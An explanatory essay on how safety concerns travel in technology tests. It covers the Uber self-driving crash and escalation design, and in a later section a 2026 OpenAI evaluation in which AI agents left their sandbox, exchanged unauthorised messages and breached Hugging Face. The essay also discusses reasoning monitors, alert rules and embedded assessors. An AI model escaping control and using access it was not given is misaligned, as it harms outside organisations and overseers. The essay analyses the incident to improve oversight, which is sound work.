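The best-documented example of danger to outsiders comes from Uber. In early 2018, its Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) was testing self-driving Volvo SUVs on public roads in several cities. The centre in Tempe, Arizona, had 40 cars, 254 operators and 16 supervisors. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the test in detail in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

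#### What the operators were told

Operators knew they were testing an unfinished system. Their training lasted at least three weeks and covered the limits of the software. On a closed track, they practised looking out for pedestrians, including dummies that crossed outside a crosswalk. They had to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. ATG banned phone use, but the ban was part of a longer policy booklet, and operators did not sign it separately.

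The NTSB ruled out ignorance of the system as a factor in the later crash, so by the standard of informed participation, these workers were better off than most. They also told investigators that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, but Uber's software did not account for that possibility when it predicted where a person would go. ATG had no dedicated safety manager whose job was to combine what the operators knew about the road with what the developers knew about the software's predictions.

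#### From two operators to one

At first, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, ATG gave both jobs to a single operator with a tablet. It told the NTSB that the tablet had made recording simpler and that the change allowed it to run more cars.

In Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, recalled that all his colleagues in training were "very uneasy" about combining solo driving with long distances. Leaders wanted operators to "crush miles", and by late 2017 Uber boasted of 84,000 miles a week. Other staff heard that the company wanted to spread its labour costs over more miles, but Uber said that cost was not a factor.

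Operators soon found it harder to stay off their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, ATG caught 18 of them breaking the phone ban, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Two of those dismissed told Wired that they would not have taken out their phones with a colleague in the car. ATG encouraged operators to report themselves and each other for such violations. This was a kind of duty to raise concerns, but it focused on the conduct of the people in the cars and would not by itself prompt a review of the decision to remove the second operator.

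#### Robbie Miller's email

On 13 March 2018, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives and company lawyers. Packt names Eric Meyhofer, the head of ATG, among the recipients. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) quotes from the 890-word email. Miller wrote that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February", that several drivers did not appear to have proper vetting or training, and that "we shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles". Smart Cities Dive reports that he also said backup drivers had to take control every one to three miles. According to Wired, he asked Uber to restore the second operator and sharply cut the number of cars.

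Miller's figures differ from the NTSB's. At 84,000 miles a week, one collision every 15,000 miles would mean five or six a week. The NTSB's summary of ATG's records lists only 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over about a year and a half, and in 33 of those another vehicle hit the test car. Miller probably also counted minor scrapes or damage while a person was driving. An executive who doubted his figures had good reason to ask him what they covered.

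None of the executives seems to have replied to the email, and Miller left the company three days later, according to The Week's *Uber was warned of driverless car dangers before fatal crash*, which relies on another newspaper. He had raised a narrower matter before. According to Packt, he wrote a report after a near-crash in November 2017, asked for an investigation, and was told that "incidents like that happen all of the time". Uber told Corbett that an internal safety review had included the information in the email, but the review took place after the crash.

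Miller met De George's second and third conditions, though he was not one of the people in the cars. The executives had only five days, which was little time to hire and train a second operator for every car, but they could have paused the tests. ATG stopped testing in all its centres on 19 March, the day after the crash.

#### The crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. There was no crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, was alone in the car. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds:

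- 5.6 seconds before impact, the car's radar detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle. The software then switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and lost track of her earlier movement each time.
- 1.2 seconds before impact, it recognised an emergency. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second, in case of a false alarm and to let the operator take over.
- 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually.
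- 0.02 seconds before impact, Vasquez took the wheel. The car was travelling at 39 miles an hour.

Uber's system also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while it was driving the car, because the two could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash. The emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

Vasquez had looked down towards the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds. A television show was streaming on her personal phone, but her lawyers said she was looking at work messages on another phone, according to WSIU's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

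#### What the safety board found

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails, as contributing factors. It traced all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

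ATG had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations doubled as safety manager without experience in the field, so the person in charge of the tests was also supposed to question them. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings from the cameras inside the cars, and Vasquez's supervisor did not mention reviewing any of hers.

#### Who was prosecuted

The prosecutor of another Arizona county reviewed the case because the local office had worked with Uber. Polk (2019) wrote in a short letter, without giving reasons, that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Uber settled with Herzberg's relatives.

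In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She was the only person to face charges. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. WSIU reports that the prosecutor told the court Vasquez had one job, to keep her eyes on the road, and that her lawyer replied that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee and it had only been a matter of time.

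### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the person nearest an automated system to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, that person can take most of the blame despite having had limited control, while the technology's reputation survives. Kroll and colleagues apply the idea to Vasquez.

Elish developed it from older accidents. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers soon blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, which the operators needed to know, and managers had put up with clogged filters for weeks. She contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its technicians could not see that anything was wrong,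 and by the time the public heard of the accidents, investigators had already blamed the manufacturer. An operator is therefore more likely to take the blame if the accident makes headlines at once and the operator seems to have had a chance to step in.

Vasquez had more control than the metaphor suggests, since she could have braked. She also broke a rule that she knew, so some of the blame is hers. But the NTSB describes people as very poor at watching for rare failures, and her car had prompted her to take over only once in 39 minutes. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green finds it inexplicable that the board recognised this and still named her as the probable cause. The metaphor best fits how punishment was distributed. The people who removed the second operator and disabled Volvo's brakes had far more control over the test than she did, and none of them went to court. Polk may have been right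 about the criminal law, which does not punish every bad decision, but the result was still lopsided.

Philosophers separate blame after an accident from responsibility for preventing one. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarises a scheme by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci in which a "culpability gap" means nobody can be blamed, and an "active responsibility gap" means nobody is in a position to prevent the harm. There was no culpability gap in Arizona, because the courts held Vasquez to blame. But there had been an active responsibility gap for months, while trainers felt uneasy and nobody answered a manager's warning.

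A duty to raise concerns can create a moral crumple zone. Suppose the warehouse company makes the technician responsible for reporting faults but provides no logs, no description of normal movement and no time to write reports. After an injury, the company can point out that the technician failed to report the fault. Faas, Uth and colleagues argue in *Don't blame me* (2026) that people who oversee AI need both knowledge and real influence over events before they can be morally responsible for the outcome. The same should hold for people with a duty to report. The technician also can't count on the public to take these conditions into account. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites studies in which people held the occupants of fully automated vehicles responsible, partly because they expected the occupants to foresee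 harm.

### How road-test rules have changed

ATG changed its rules before it resumed testing in December 2018. It went back to two operators per car, installed cameras that warned operators who looked away, and set up a separate safety department. It also introduced "concern reporting", which allowed any employee to report an issue and ask for testing to stop, but didn't require them to. Under this system, Miller would have had a better place to send his email. In 2020 Uber agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles.

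Public rules have changed more slowly. At the time of the crash, Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing with a person in the car. In letters from December 2019, the NTSB (2019) asked the state to require companies to submit a plan for dealing with crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review the plan before granting a permit. It also asked NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, to require safety assessments from companies and evaluate them. By then, only 16 companies had submitted one voluntarily, although 62 had permits to test in California alone. A 2021 Arizona statute did not introduce the permit review that the NTSB had requested.

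NHTSA instead ordered companies in June 2021 to report crashes in which an automated driving system had been in use shortly before the impact. Under such an order, some of the small collisions that worried Miller would have reached the regulator within weeks, without any employee having to speak up. The agency relaxed the order in 2025, partly by no longer requiring reports of some crashes with only minor damage. Crash reports also don't capture a training department's unease, because companies file them only after a crash.

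Britain has gone further in moving responsibility away from the person in the driver's seat. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects that person from prosecution for the way an authorised car drives itself, and makes it a crime for the company behind the system to withhold certain safety information. But the Act mainly covers cars approved for use, so it does little for a safety driver in an ordinary prototype test.

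Some operators no longer ride in the car. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on an investigation that began in February 2026, describes how companies still rely on remote workers to help their vehicles through difficult situations. The car cannot hurt a remote worker, who may see only the moments when it needs help. Rules about a driver's hands and eyes do not cover when that worker should report a pattern of problems.

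### Dividing the duty

Organisations with good safety records in dangerous industries tend to spread safety duties widely but make it clear who decides, as Kroll and colleagues note. For the warehouse trial, that means giving each of the four candidates a different duty:

- **Whoever notices** something odd reports it to a named person. The duty covers what people saw, not what they missed, and it begins only once the company has explained how the arm should behave.
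- **The test lead** asks for concerns every shift, checks them and records what he or she decided and why.
- **The safety officer** gets a copy of each report and must raise the matter again if the lead has not dealt with it in time. He or she cannot also be the person running the trial, as at ATG.
- **The sponsor** asks at fixed points which concerns are still open, and answers for any decision that removes a safeguard.

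Giving four people a duty creates a risk that each will rely on the other three, as in the waiting room. But these duties overlap only partly. The technician cannot assume that the sponsor has reported the movements, because the sponsor's job is to ask about them. If a picker is hurt, the records will also show whether the technician kept quiet or the lead ignored a report.

The sponsor's duty is the one companies are most likely to leave out, and it would have mattered most in Tempe. Whoever approved testing with one operator would have had to explain in writing what would replace the second operator's monitoring. A tablet would have been a weak answer because it took the remaining operator's eyes off the road.

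## How a concern reaches someone who can stop the test

A technician who reports three fast movements has done what the company asked, but the arm keeps running until someone who can stop it acts on the report. Escalation means passing a concern upward or outward until it reaches such a person. One conversation may be enough in a small test, but in a large company several people can each handle a concern sensibly without it reaching anyone with the power to act.

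### Eight steps

| Step | What often goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | People don't know what normal behaviour looks like | A briefing, and automatic monitoring of whatever nobody watches |
| Record | The details stay in someone's memory or in a chat | A two-minute form, and logs that save themselves |
| Deliver | The report goes to a shared inbox or to a colleague without power | A named recipient and a named deputy |
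| Acknowledge | The sender cannot tell whether anyone has read it | A time limit, after which the report goes to the next person |
| Assess | The assessor looks at one report and does not know about earlier ones | A single log of all concerns, which the assessor must check |
| Decide | Nobody decides, so the test simply continues | A deadline, a written reason for any refusal, and a pause if the deadline passes |
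| Report back | The sender never hears the outcome and says nothing next time | A short reply giving the decision and the reason |
| Go outside | Workers do not know whom else they may tell, or when | The name of an outside body and a clear point at which to contact it |

If each of the first six steps works 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that a concern leads to a proper decision is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. A company can therefore lose almost half of all concerns even though each step usually works.

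A second route, such as a copy of each report to the safety officer, raises the figure to about 75 per cent if the two routes share only the first step. If the same manager also decides on both routes, the figure is about 71 per cent. The real gain is probably smaller, because the same deadline can put pressure on everyone who handles the report.

The written reason for a refusal lets other people check the decision. If the test lead writes that the arm moves suddenly only during calibration, a fourth sudden movement during normal work proves the reason wrong and reopens the question. If the lead writes only that the trial has to finish by Friday, the safety officer can see that nobody has answered the concern.

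### Stop authority

Stop authority is the recognised power to halt a test at once, without prior approval. It shortens the sequence, because a technician who has it only needs to notice the problem and press the button. If each step works 90 per cent of the time, the arm stops in 81 per cent of cases. The other steps still matter, but they happen while the arm is off.

People may not press a stop button if they expect trouble for it, so the company has to promise that nobody will suffer for a mistaken stop made in good faith. The test lead can make the promise believable by thanking the first person who stops a robot arm when nothing is wrong. The company also has to work out how to stop each machine safely. A robot arm holding a heavy box must not drop it, and a test car should pull over rather than brake in the middle of a motorway.

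Restarting a test needs stricter rules than stopping one. If the test lead alone can switch the arm back on after five minutes, the technician has only paused the test. A better rule requires a second person, such as the safety officer, to agree that someone has found the cause or made the arm safe without knowing the cause.

The authority to stop a test is best suited to sudden physical dangers. A picker worn out by the arm's pace needs a decision within days about breaks or speed, which an emergency stop would not provide. When a computer runs thousands of model tests at once, often at night, there may be nobody watching who could stop them. The company then needs software that pauses the runs and a person on call who decides whether they may continue.

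### The warehouse trial, step by step

With these remedies in place, the invented warehouse trial could go like this:

1. At 10:12 the technician sees the third fast movement and stops the arm.
2. The technician fills in a short form with the time, the position of the arm and what it was carrying. The controller saves its logs.
3. The form goes to the test lead, with a copy to the safety officer.
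4. The lead has 15 minutes to acknowledge it. If there is no reply, the safety officer takes over.
5. The lead searches the log of concerns and finds that a picker reported a "jerk" in week two. The lead also asks the vendor whether other customers have seen the same thing.
6. By the end of the shift, the lead decides to keep the arm off overnight. The next day it may run at half speed behind a fence, and the safety officer agrees in writing.
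7. The technician hears the decision and the reason. So do the pickers, because nobody has yet ruled out a dangerous fault.
8. If the lead had restarted the arm without a check, the technician could have gone to the safety officer, then to the sponsor, and then to the public workplace safety inspectorate. In an emergency, the technician could skip the first two.

The fifth step is easy to leave out. Three movements in one morning might come from a loose cable, but another several weeks earlier suggests an intermittent fault. The lead would not learn about that earlier movement by inspecting the arm that day.

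### OpenAI's evaluations in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models left the isolated environment where the company was testing their cybersecurity skills and broke into other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's. This was a laboratory evaluation rather than a field test, but it ran on computer systems that OpenAI's researchers used every day, and warnings about it had to pass through a large company while it carried on its normal work.

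| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Months earlier | Two employees email executives about poor monitoring | Executives reply that the tests have to go ahead quickly |
| Late May | A team sees an agent exchanging messages without permission, and agents reaching the internet when they should not | The leaders who handle the July incident do not know what this activity means |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
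| 5 July | The security team opens an incident after an internal service fails | The team repairs the service, and evaluations resume |
| 19 July | Another alert points to unusual activity | OpenAI starts to stop the evaluation runs |

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI linked its own models to the intrusion on 20 July and announced this the next day.

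#### The two employees' emails

The earliest of these warnings reached OpenAI's leadership. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, the two employees wrote that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests needed to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no new safeguards.

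The New York Times saw the messages, so there is good evidence that the exchange took place. The claim that nothing changed afterwards depends on the two anonymous employees. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for them, but recognises that it has to improve faster (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, in Chinese).

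OpenAI's own account suggests that the two employees had identified a real weakness. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits that it did not run its monitors of models' written reasoning on these evaluations, although it used them on many training runs and most internal coding work. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI made it after the event, when it knew what to look for. It is also unclear whether the employees had these evaluations in mind.

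In terms of the eight steps, the emails arrived and somebody answered them. The executives made a decision, but they cited the schedule as their reason and did not address whether the monitoring was good enough. Requiring a written reason would have made no difference unless someone outside the chain of command had also read it.

#### The warnings of May and June

The team that noticed the unauthorised activity in May had information that the leaders handling the July incident needed. OpenAI says the "significance" of the agents' communication was "not apparent" to those leaders. It does not say in its blog post whether the May team told anyone, so the failure may have been in recording the concern, delivering it or assessing it. The company was still reviewing its procedures in August.

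Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* takes its account of the June alert from OpenAI's longer technical report. The on-call staff traced the alert to agents that were using their unauthorised messages to get further into the network, and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. They understood much of what was happening, but they may not have had the information from May, which would have shown them that the problem was at least a month old.

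These employees should not be judged too harshly, because people on call deal with many alerts that come to nothing, and they did not know how this one would end. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run, which suggests that the rules were not clear enough in June. Someone unsure whether they may stop an expensive evaluation will probably let it continue.

A stop alone might not have prevented the breach either. In early July, the evaluations resumed only after the security team had closed the weaknesses it knew about, but within days the models had found other ways out. The team had repaired the damaged service without understanding that the models would try again. The May observation would have been most useful when somebody had to decide whether it was safe to restart.

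OpenAI admitted a mistake in its blog post, writing that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In the technical report, as Axios quotes it, OpenAI wrote that the signals "could have" done so, which concedes only that an earlier response was possible.

#### Two explanations

OpenAI's account is mainly that staff had several pieces of evidence but nobody put them together in time. The New York Times story is mainly about executives who heard a clear warning and chose speed. Both can be true, since they concern different people at different times, but they call for different remedies. Better alerts and a shared log would help with scattered information, but not if the executives who receive it still put the release date first.

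An earlier pattern at OpenAI makes the second explanation more plausible. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on accounts from five people familiar with the matter, reports that some staff had complained about weak security even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. They took their complaints to top executives and the board, and some came away believing management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

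These complaints were about outsiders stealing OpenAI's secrets, not about models escaping from tests, and five sources are too few to represent the whole company. OpenAI's spokesperson Elana Widmann told Reuters that the company invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed that the programme was working. One of the sources said that in August an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. If so, OpenAI could find people for security work once it considered the problem urgent, although the move came after the breach.

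#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning whenever the model uses tools in training or evaluation. The requirement covers models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. Automated alerts page researchers and security engineers directly. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

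In June, on-call staff confirmed the activity behind the alert but decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Under the new 30-minute rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false to keep the evaluation running, and they could not have done so because they had confirmed the activity. The rule would therefore have stopped the evaluation two weeks before the breach, provided that OpenAI classed the alert as one of the most severe.

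But the 30-minute limit applies only to alerts from monitoring systems. An email from a worried employee does not page anyone or start the time limit. The two employees were worried about missing monitoring, which no monitor can report. For such concerns, OpenAI's staff still depend on their managers and the company's general policy for raising concerns.

### Company policies on raising concerns

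OpenAI (2026) published the current version of its *Raising Concerns Policy* in January, about half a year before the breach. The policy covers employees, contractors and interns. It separates misconduct, such as fraud or bypassing access controls, from "AI Safety Concerns", which are good-faith worries that the company's technology could harm customers or others. A person can raise a safety concern without showing that a colleague broke a rule.

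Staff should normally discuss safety concerns with their colleagues, because such questions often require a lot of background knowledge. Managers are expected to pass issues on promptly. If discussion does not work or feels uncomfortable, an employee can go at any time to the Compliance team or to the Integrity Line, an anonymous service that is open 24 hours a day, according to OpenAI (2026). Compliance reviews the concern with experts and can send it to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Employees may also contact a public authority without telling OpenAI first.

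The review checks only whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and the policy states that it is not a formal investigation. If the executives who answered the two emails had the authority to set the pace of testing and had read the objections, a reviewer could conclude that the process had worked. The policy helps people raise a concern with decision-makers who have not heard it, but it offers much less to someone whose concern they have heard and rejected.

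OpenAI's reporting procedure is also slow for a live test. For misconduct reports, OpenAI aims to send an acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days. For safety concerns, Compliance promises only to give notice when its review has finished. Even if the 30-day target had applied to a report made on the day of the June alert, the update would not have been due until 27 July, more than two weeks after the models broke into Hugging Face. The procedure also doesn't let an employee pause a test during the review.

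In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI, a non-profit that supports people who report problems in AI companies, judged OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company's. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the previous version and found that the new one addressed eight at least partly. It criticised the policy for giving employees who disagree with an outcome no appeal and no direct path to the board's committee. It also found no published figures on how the system performs and no commitment to the monthly updates that California's SB 53 requires. AIWI counted the two-day and 30-day limits as a major improvement, but they are one only for reports of misconduct.

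Other developers have published less:

| Developer | Route for concerns | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Normal discussion, then Compliance or an anonymous line, which can lead to a board committee | No deadline for safety concerns and no appeal |
| Anthropic | A published policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety framework | Narrower than OpenAI's, because it starts from a breach |
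| Alibaba | Reports to a Compliance Officer about breaches of the law or company rules | A danger that breaks no rule may not be covered |
| xAI | An internal policy that the company did not publish | Outsiders cannot check it |

The entry on Anthropic comes from AIWI. The one on Alibaba comes from Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), part of the non-profit's project grading AI companies on safety. In the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025), xAI said it kept its policy private because the policy applies only to its employees. That is a weak reason, since people deciding whether to work there might want to read it. AIWI found in January 2026 that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had still not published their policies. The table compares only what companies promise, not what happens when somebody reports a concern, since a published policy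 may go unused and an unpublished one may be good.

A reporting route must also lead to someone who can stop the test. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria taken mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. An employee relying only on such a framework would not know whom to persuade. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a position in detail. Companies may have clearer rules in private, and several have probably revised their frameworks since.

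### Assessors who work inside the company

An outsider working inside the company could take a concern past a manager who does not want to hear it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI developers give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees to systems, documents and staff. Among other things, the evaluators would check whether alerts about the company's own AI agents reach the right people and get a proper review.

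The proposal has three levels:

1. **A senior employee responsible for safety** receives the evaluators' findings and is formally accountable for the company's response.
2. **The board or another oversight body** hears about serious concerns, and about those that the company has left unresolved. At OpenAI this could be the Safety and Security Committee, and at Anthropic the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board.
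3. **A government body** hears about especially serious or unresolved concerns if the first two levels have failed. Charnock and colleagues see this as a later step, once such assessments are better established.

The evaluators would also publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive details but not findings that merely embarrass it, and would have to publish a plan for dealing with the recommendations. Publication puts pressure on a company that ignores its evaluators, but it is too slow for an evaluation that goes wrong within two weeks. Urgent findings would have to go through the three levels.

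In OpenAI's case, an assessor reading the incident logs in late June could have asked other teams whether they had seen anything similar. Staff might also have been more willing to describe their worries to someone who does not decide their promotions. Charnock and colleagues note that employees may reveal concerns to evaluators that they have not raised with management. They also warn that staff may instead censor themselves or move sensitive conversations elsewhere. OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 may have made staff more likely to do this.

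Experience so far is limited to two short visits. METR spent three weeks at Anthropic, then METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI to investigate the July incident. At OpenAI, they could not question the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The heads of both companies have since promised to host evaluators with employee-like access, and Anthropic's has promised to do so on an ongoing basis.

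None of the three levels lets the assessor stop a test. An assessor who sees a dangerous run can only call the senior employee, and the run continues until that person acts. Charnock and colleagues could reply that outsiders might halt important work by mistake because they know the systems less well than the staff do. A limited power would address most of this worry. For example, the assessor could demand a one-hour pause, during which the senior employee must either extend it or give a written reason for resuming the run.

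The third level also needs a public authority with the right to act. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but only once a model is on the market. The model that caused most of the damage in July was for internal use only. An assessor who reported the incident to the European authorities might therefore have found that the company had no duty to do so.

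### Delay and false alarms

Sponsors often object that adding channels and letting more people stop a test will slow every test. Someone will always have a concern, and a rival that tests faster may reach the market first. Needless stops would also make people less alert, as needless briefings do.

The objection about channels is partly right. In OpenAI's case, one team knew about the May activity, the on-call staff knew about the June alert, and other leaders dealt with the July incident. A new hotline could have split the evidence further. Extra channels help only if every report goes into the same log and one person is responsible for reading all of it. An anonymous line can meet this condition if it removes the sender's name and keeps the technical details.

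Whether stops cost too much depends on how long they last and what they prevent. Suppose operators in the warehouse stop the arm by mistake twice a week, losing $200 of work each time. Over twelve weeks, that costs $4,800. A serious injury would cost $1 million, so the stops pay for themselves if they lower the chance of one by about half a percentage point. If the chance of an injury during the trial is 2 per cent, the stops would have to cut it by about a quarter. That is plausible for an arm that moves without warning, but not for a scheduling tool whose worst mistake is a bad shift plan.

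Some industries have found ways to make stops less disruptive. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who pulls the cord first calls a team leader, and the line stops only if they have not solved the problem by the time the car reaches a fixed point. OpenAI's 30-minute rule works similarly. If 95 of 100 severe alerts were false and responders could clear 80 of the false ones within half an hour, the rule would lead to 20 pauses, five of them for real problems. Tired responders may start to declare alerts false just to avoid a pause, so someone else should check a sample of the alerts they cleared.

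Experience in aviation suggests that people with the authority to stop something use it too rarely. Pilots may break off a landing at any time, and airlines generally require them to do so if the aircraft comes in too fast or too high. The Flight Safety Foundation estimated in 2017 that crews broke off only about 3 per cent of such approaches. Pilots are highly trained and their own lives are at stake, so a warehouse technician on an ordinary contract is unlikely to be more willing to stop a test. The comparison is imperfect because breaking off a landing has its own risks, while an idle robot arm is usually harmless.

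Resident inspectors work in American nuclear plants, banks and meat factories, as Charnock and colleagues point out, so a business can operate with outsiders permanently present. But assessors take up staff time, and their tests of a live monitoring system can set off false alerts. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies label the assessors' activity so that responders can filter it out.

A missed warning can also cause a much longer delay than a false alarm. After the July breach, OpenAI paused part of its training on the models it planned to release and moved staff to security and safety work. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company wrote of "significant cost and delays". Stopping one evaluation in June to find out why the agents were misbehaving would probably have taken days. It is fair to hold this comparison against the executives who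 set the rules, but not against the on-call staff, who could not know which alert would matter.

A company can check whether its stop rule works by counting how often people use it. If nobody has stopped the robot arm in twelve weeks, the arm may be very reliable, or the pickers may expect to get in trouble for pressing the button. The test lead can find out more by holding a weekly practice stop with a different picker each time and seeing who hesitates.

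## Raises, bonuses and equity that depend on success

A picker may hesitate to press the stop button because the company has promised a raise if it judges the trial a success. Success-tied pay is a raise, bonus or equity gain that a worker receives only if the test or product does well. Companies usually offer it to make people care about the result, but it can also keep them quiet.

The effect can start before anyone decides to hide anything. A technician who is counting on the raise may see an odd movement and settle for the first harmless explanation. The technician then has no concern to report, so even a good reporting system won't pick it up.

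### What it costs to speak

A simple model separates the cost of the lost raise from the cost of being punished. A worker speaks up if

*V* > *R*(*s*₀ − *s*₁) + *rL*

where

- *V* is the value the worker places on speaking, in dollars. It includes worry about the pickers, the worker's own safety and the discomfort of staying silent.
- *R* is the value of the raise.
- *s*₀ is the chance that the company judges the test a success if the worker stays silent, and *s*₁ is the chance if the worker reports.
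- *r* is the chance of retaliation, and *L* is what retaliation would cost the worker.

Suppose the technician's raise is worth $4,000. The trial has a 90 per cent chance of success if the technician says nothing and a 50 per cent chance after a report. The technician also sees a 5 per cent chance of losing the job, which would cost $60,000 in lost earnings and a worse career. The cost of speaking is then

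$4,000 × (0.9 − 0.5) + 0.05 × $60,000 = $1,600 + $3,000 = $4,600.

Technicians differ in how much they mind staying silent. If *V* is spread evenly between $0 and $10,000, 54 per cent of them would report the movements.

The $4,000 figure fits a one-off bonus better than a raise, because a raise is paid every year. If the technician expects to stay for five years, *R* is $20,000 and the cost of speaking rises to $11,000, which is more than any technician in the example would accept. A company that wants to reward a successful trial therefore discourages speaking up less if it pays a bonus than if it gives a permanent raise of the same yearly amount.

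Suppose the company pays the $4,000 for a sound test, whatever its result. A test is sound if the team kept full records, answered every concern and reached a well-supported verdict on the arm, even if that verdict is "don't buy it". The report no longer affects the technician's pay, so *s*₀ and *s*₁ are equal and the cost of speaking falls to $3,000. Under the same assumptions, 70 per cent of technicians would speak. The cost of speaking could fall further if an unreported fault made the test unsound. If a technician had an 80 per cent chance of the payment after staying silent and a 95 per cent chance after reporting, reporting would raise the expected payment by $600 and the cost would be $2,400.

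These numbers are all invented, and few people do such sums before they talk to their boss. The deterrent in the model also depends on what workers believe. If the technician thinks the company will count reports against the trial, the $1,600 is just as much of a deterrent whether or not the company intends to do so. The model has only one witness, so it leaves out the volunteer's dilemma that arises when several people have seen the movements.

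### Colleagues whose raises are also at stake

The technician's report would also reduce the expected pay of each of the 40 pickers by $1,600, or $64,000 in all. Most people would care about that at least a little, either out of sympathy or because they have to keep working with the pickers. If the technician counts each dollar a colleague loses as a personal loss of five cents, this adds $3,200 to the cost of reporting. The total cost is then $7,800, at which only 22 per cent of technicians would speak up.

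The raise can turn the pickers against a warning meant to protect them. In the earlier example, each picker's share of the expected injury cost was $500, and a warning would save half of it, $250. But the report behind that warning costs each picker $1,600 in expected pay. If only the six pickers who work within reach of the arm are in danger, each one's share is about $3,333 and a warning saves each of them about $1,667, slightly more than they lose. The other 34 lose $1,600 each and gain nothing, so a well-informed workforce might vote to keep quiet.

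When the company withholds the raises, it keeps the money, so nothing of value is lost, but the injury is a loss to everyone. The pickers' reluctance results from how the company chose to pay them, so it does not show that a warning is a bad idea on balance.

### Evidence from bonuses for low injury counts

Employers have long paid bonuses to workers who go a month or a year without a reported injury. These bonuses are the closest well-studied comparison to pay that depends on success. A worker who reports an injury loses the bonus, much as the technician who reports a concern may lose the raise.

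The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reviewed the evidence in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012). It distinguished rate-based programmes, which reward low numbers of reported injuries, from behaviour-based ones, which reward actions such as pointing out a hazard. In 2010, an estimated 22 per cent of American manufacturers had a rate-based programme and 14 per cent a behaviour-based one. Among manufacturers that did contract work, 38 per cent of those whose customers asked for their injury rates had a rate-based programme, compared with 13 per cent of the others.

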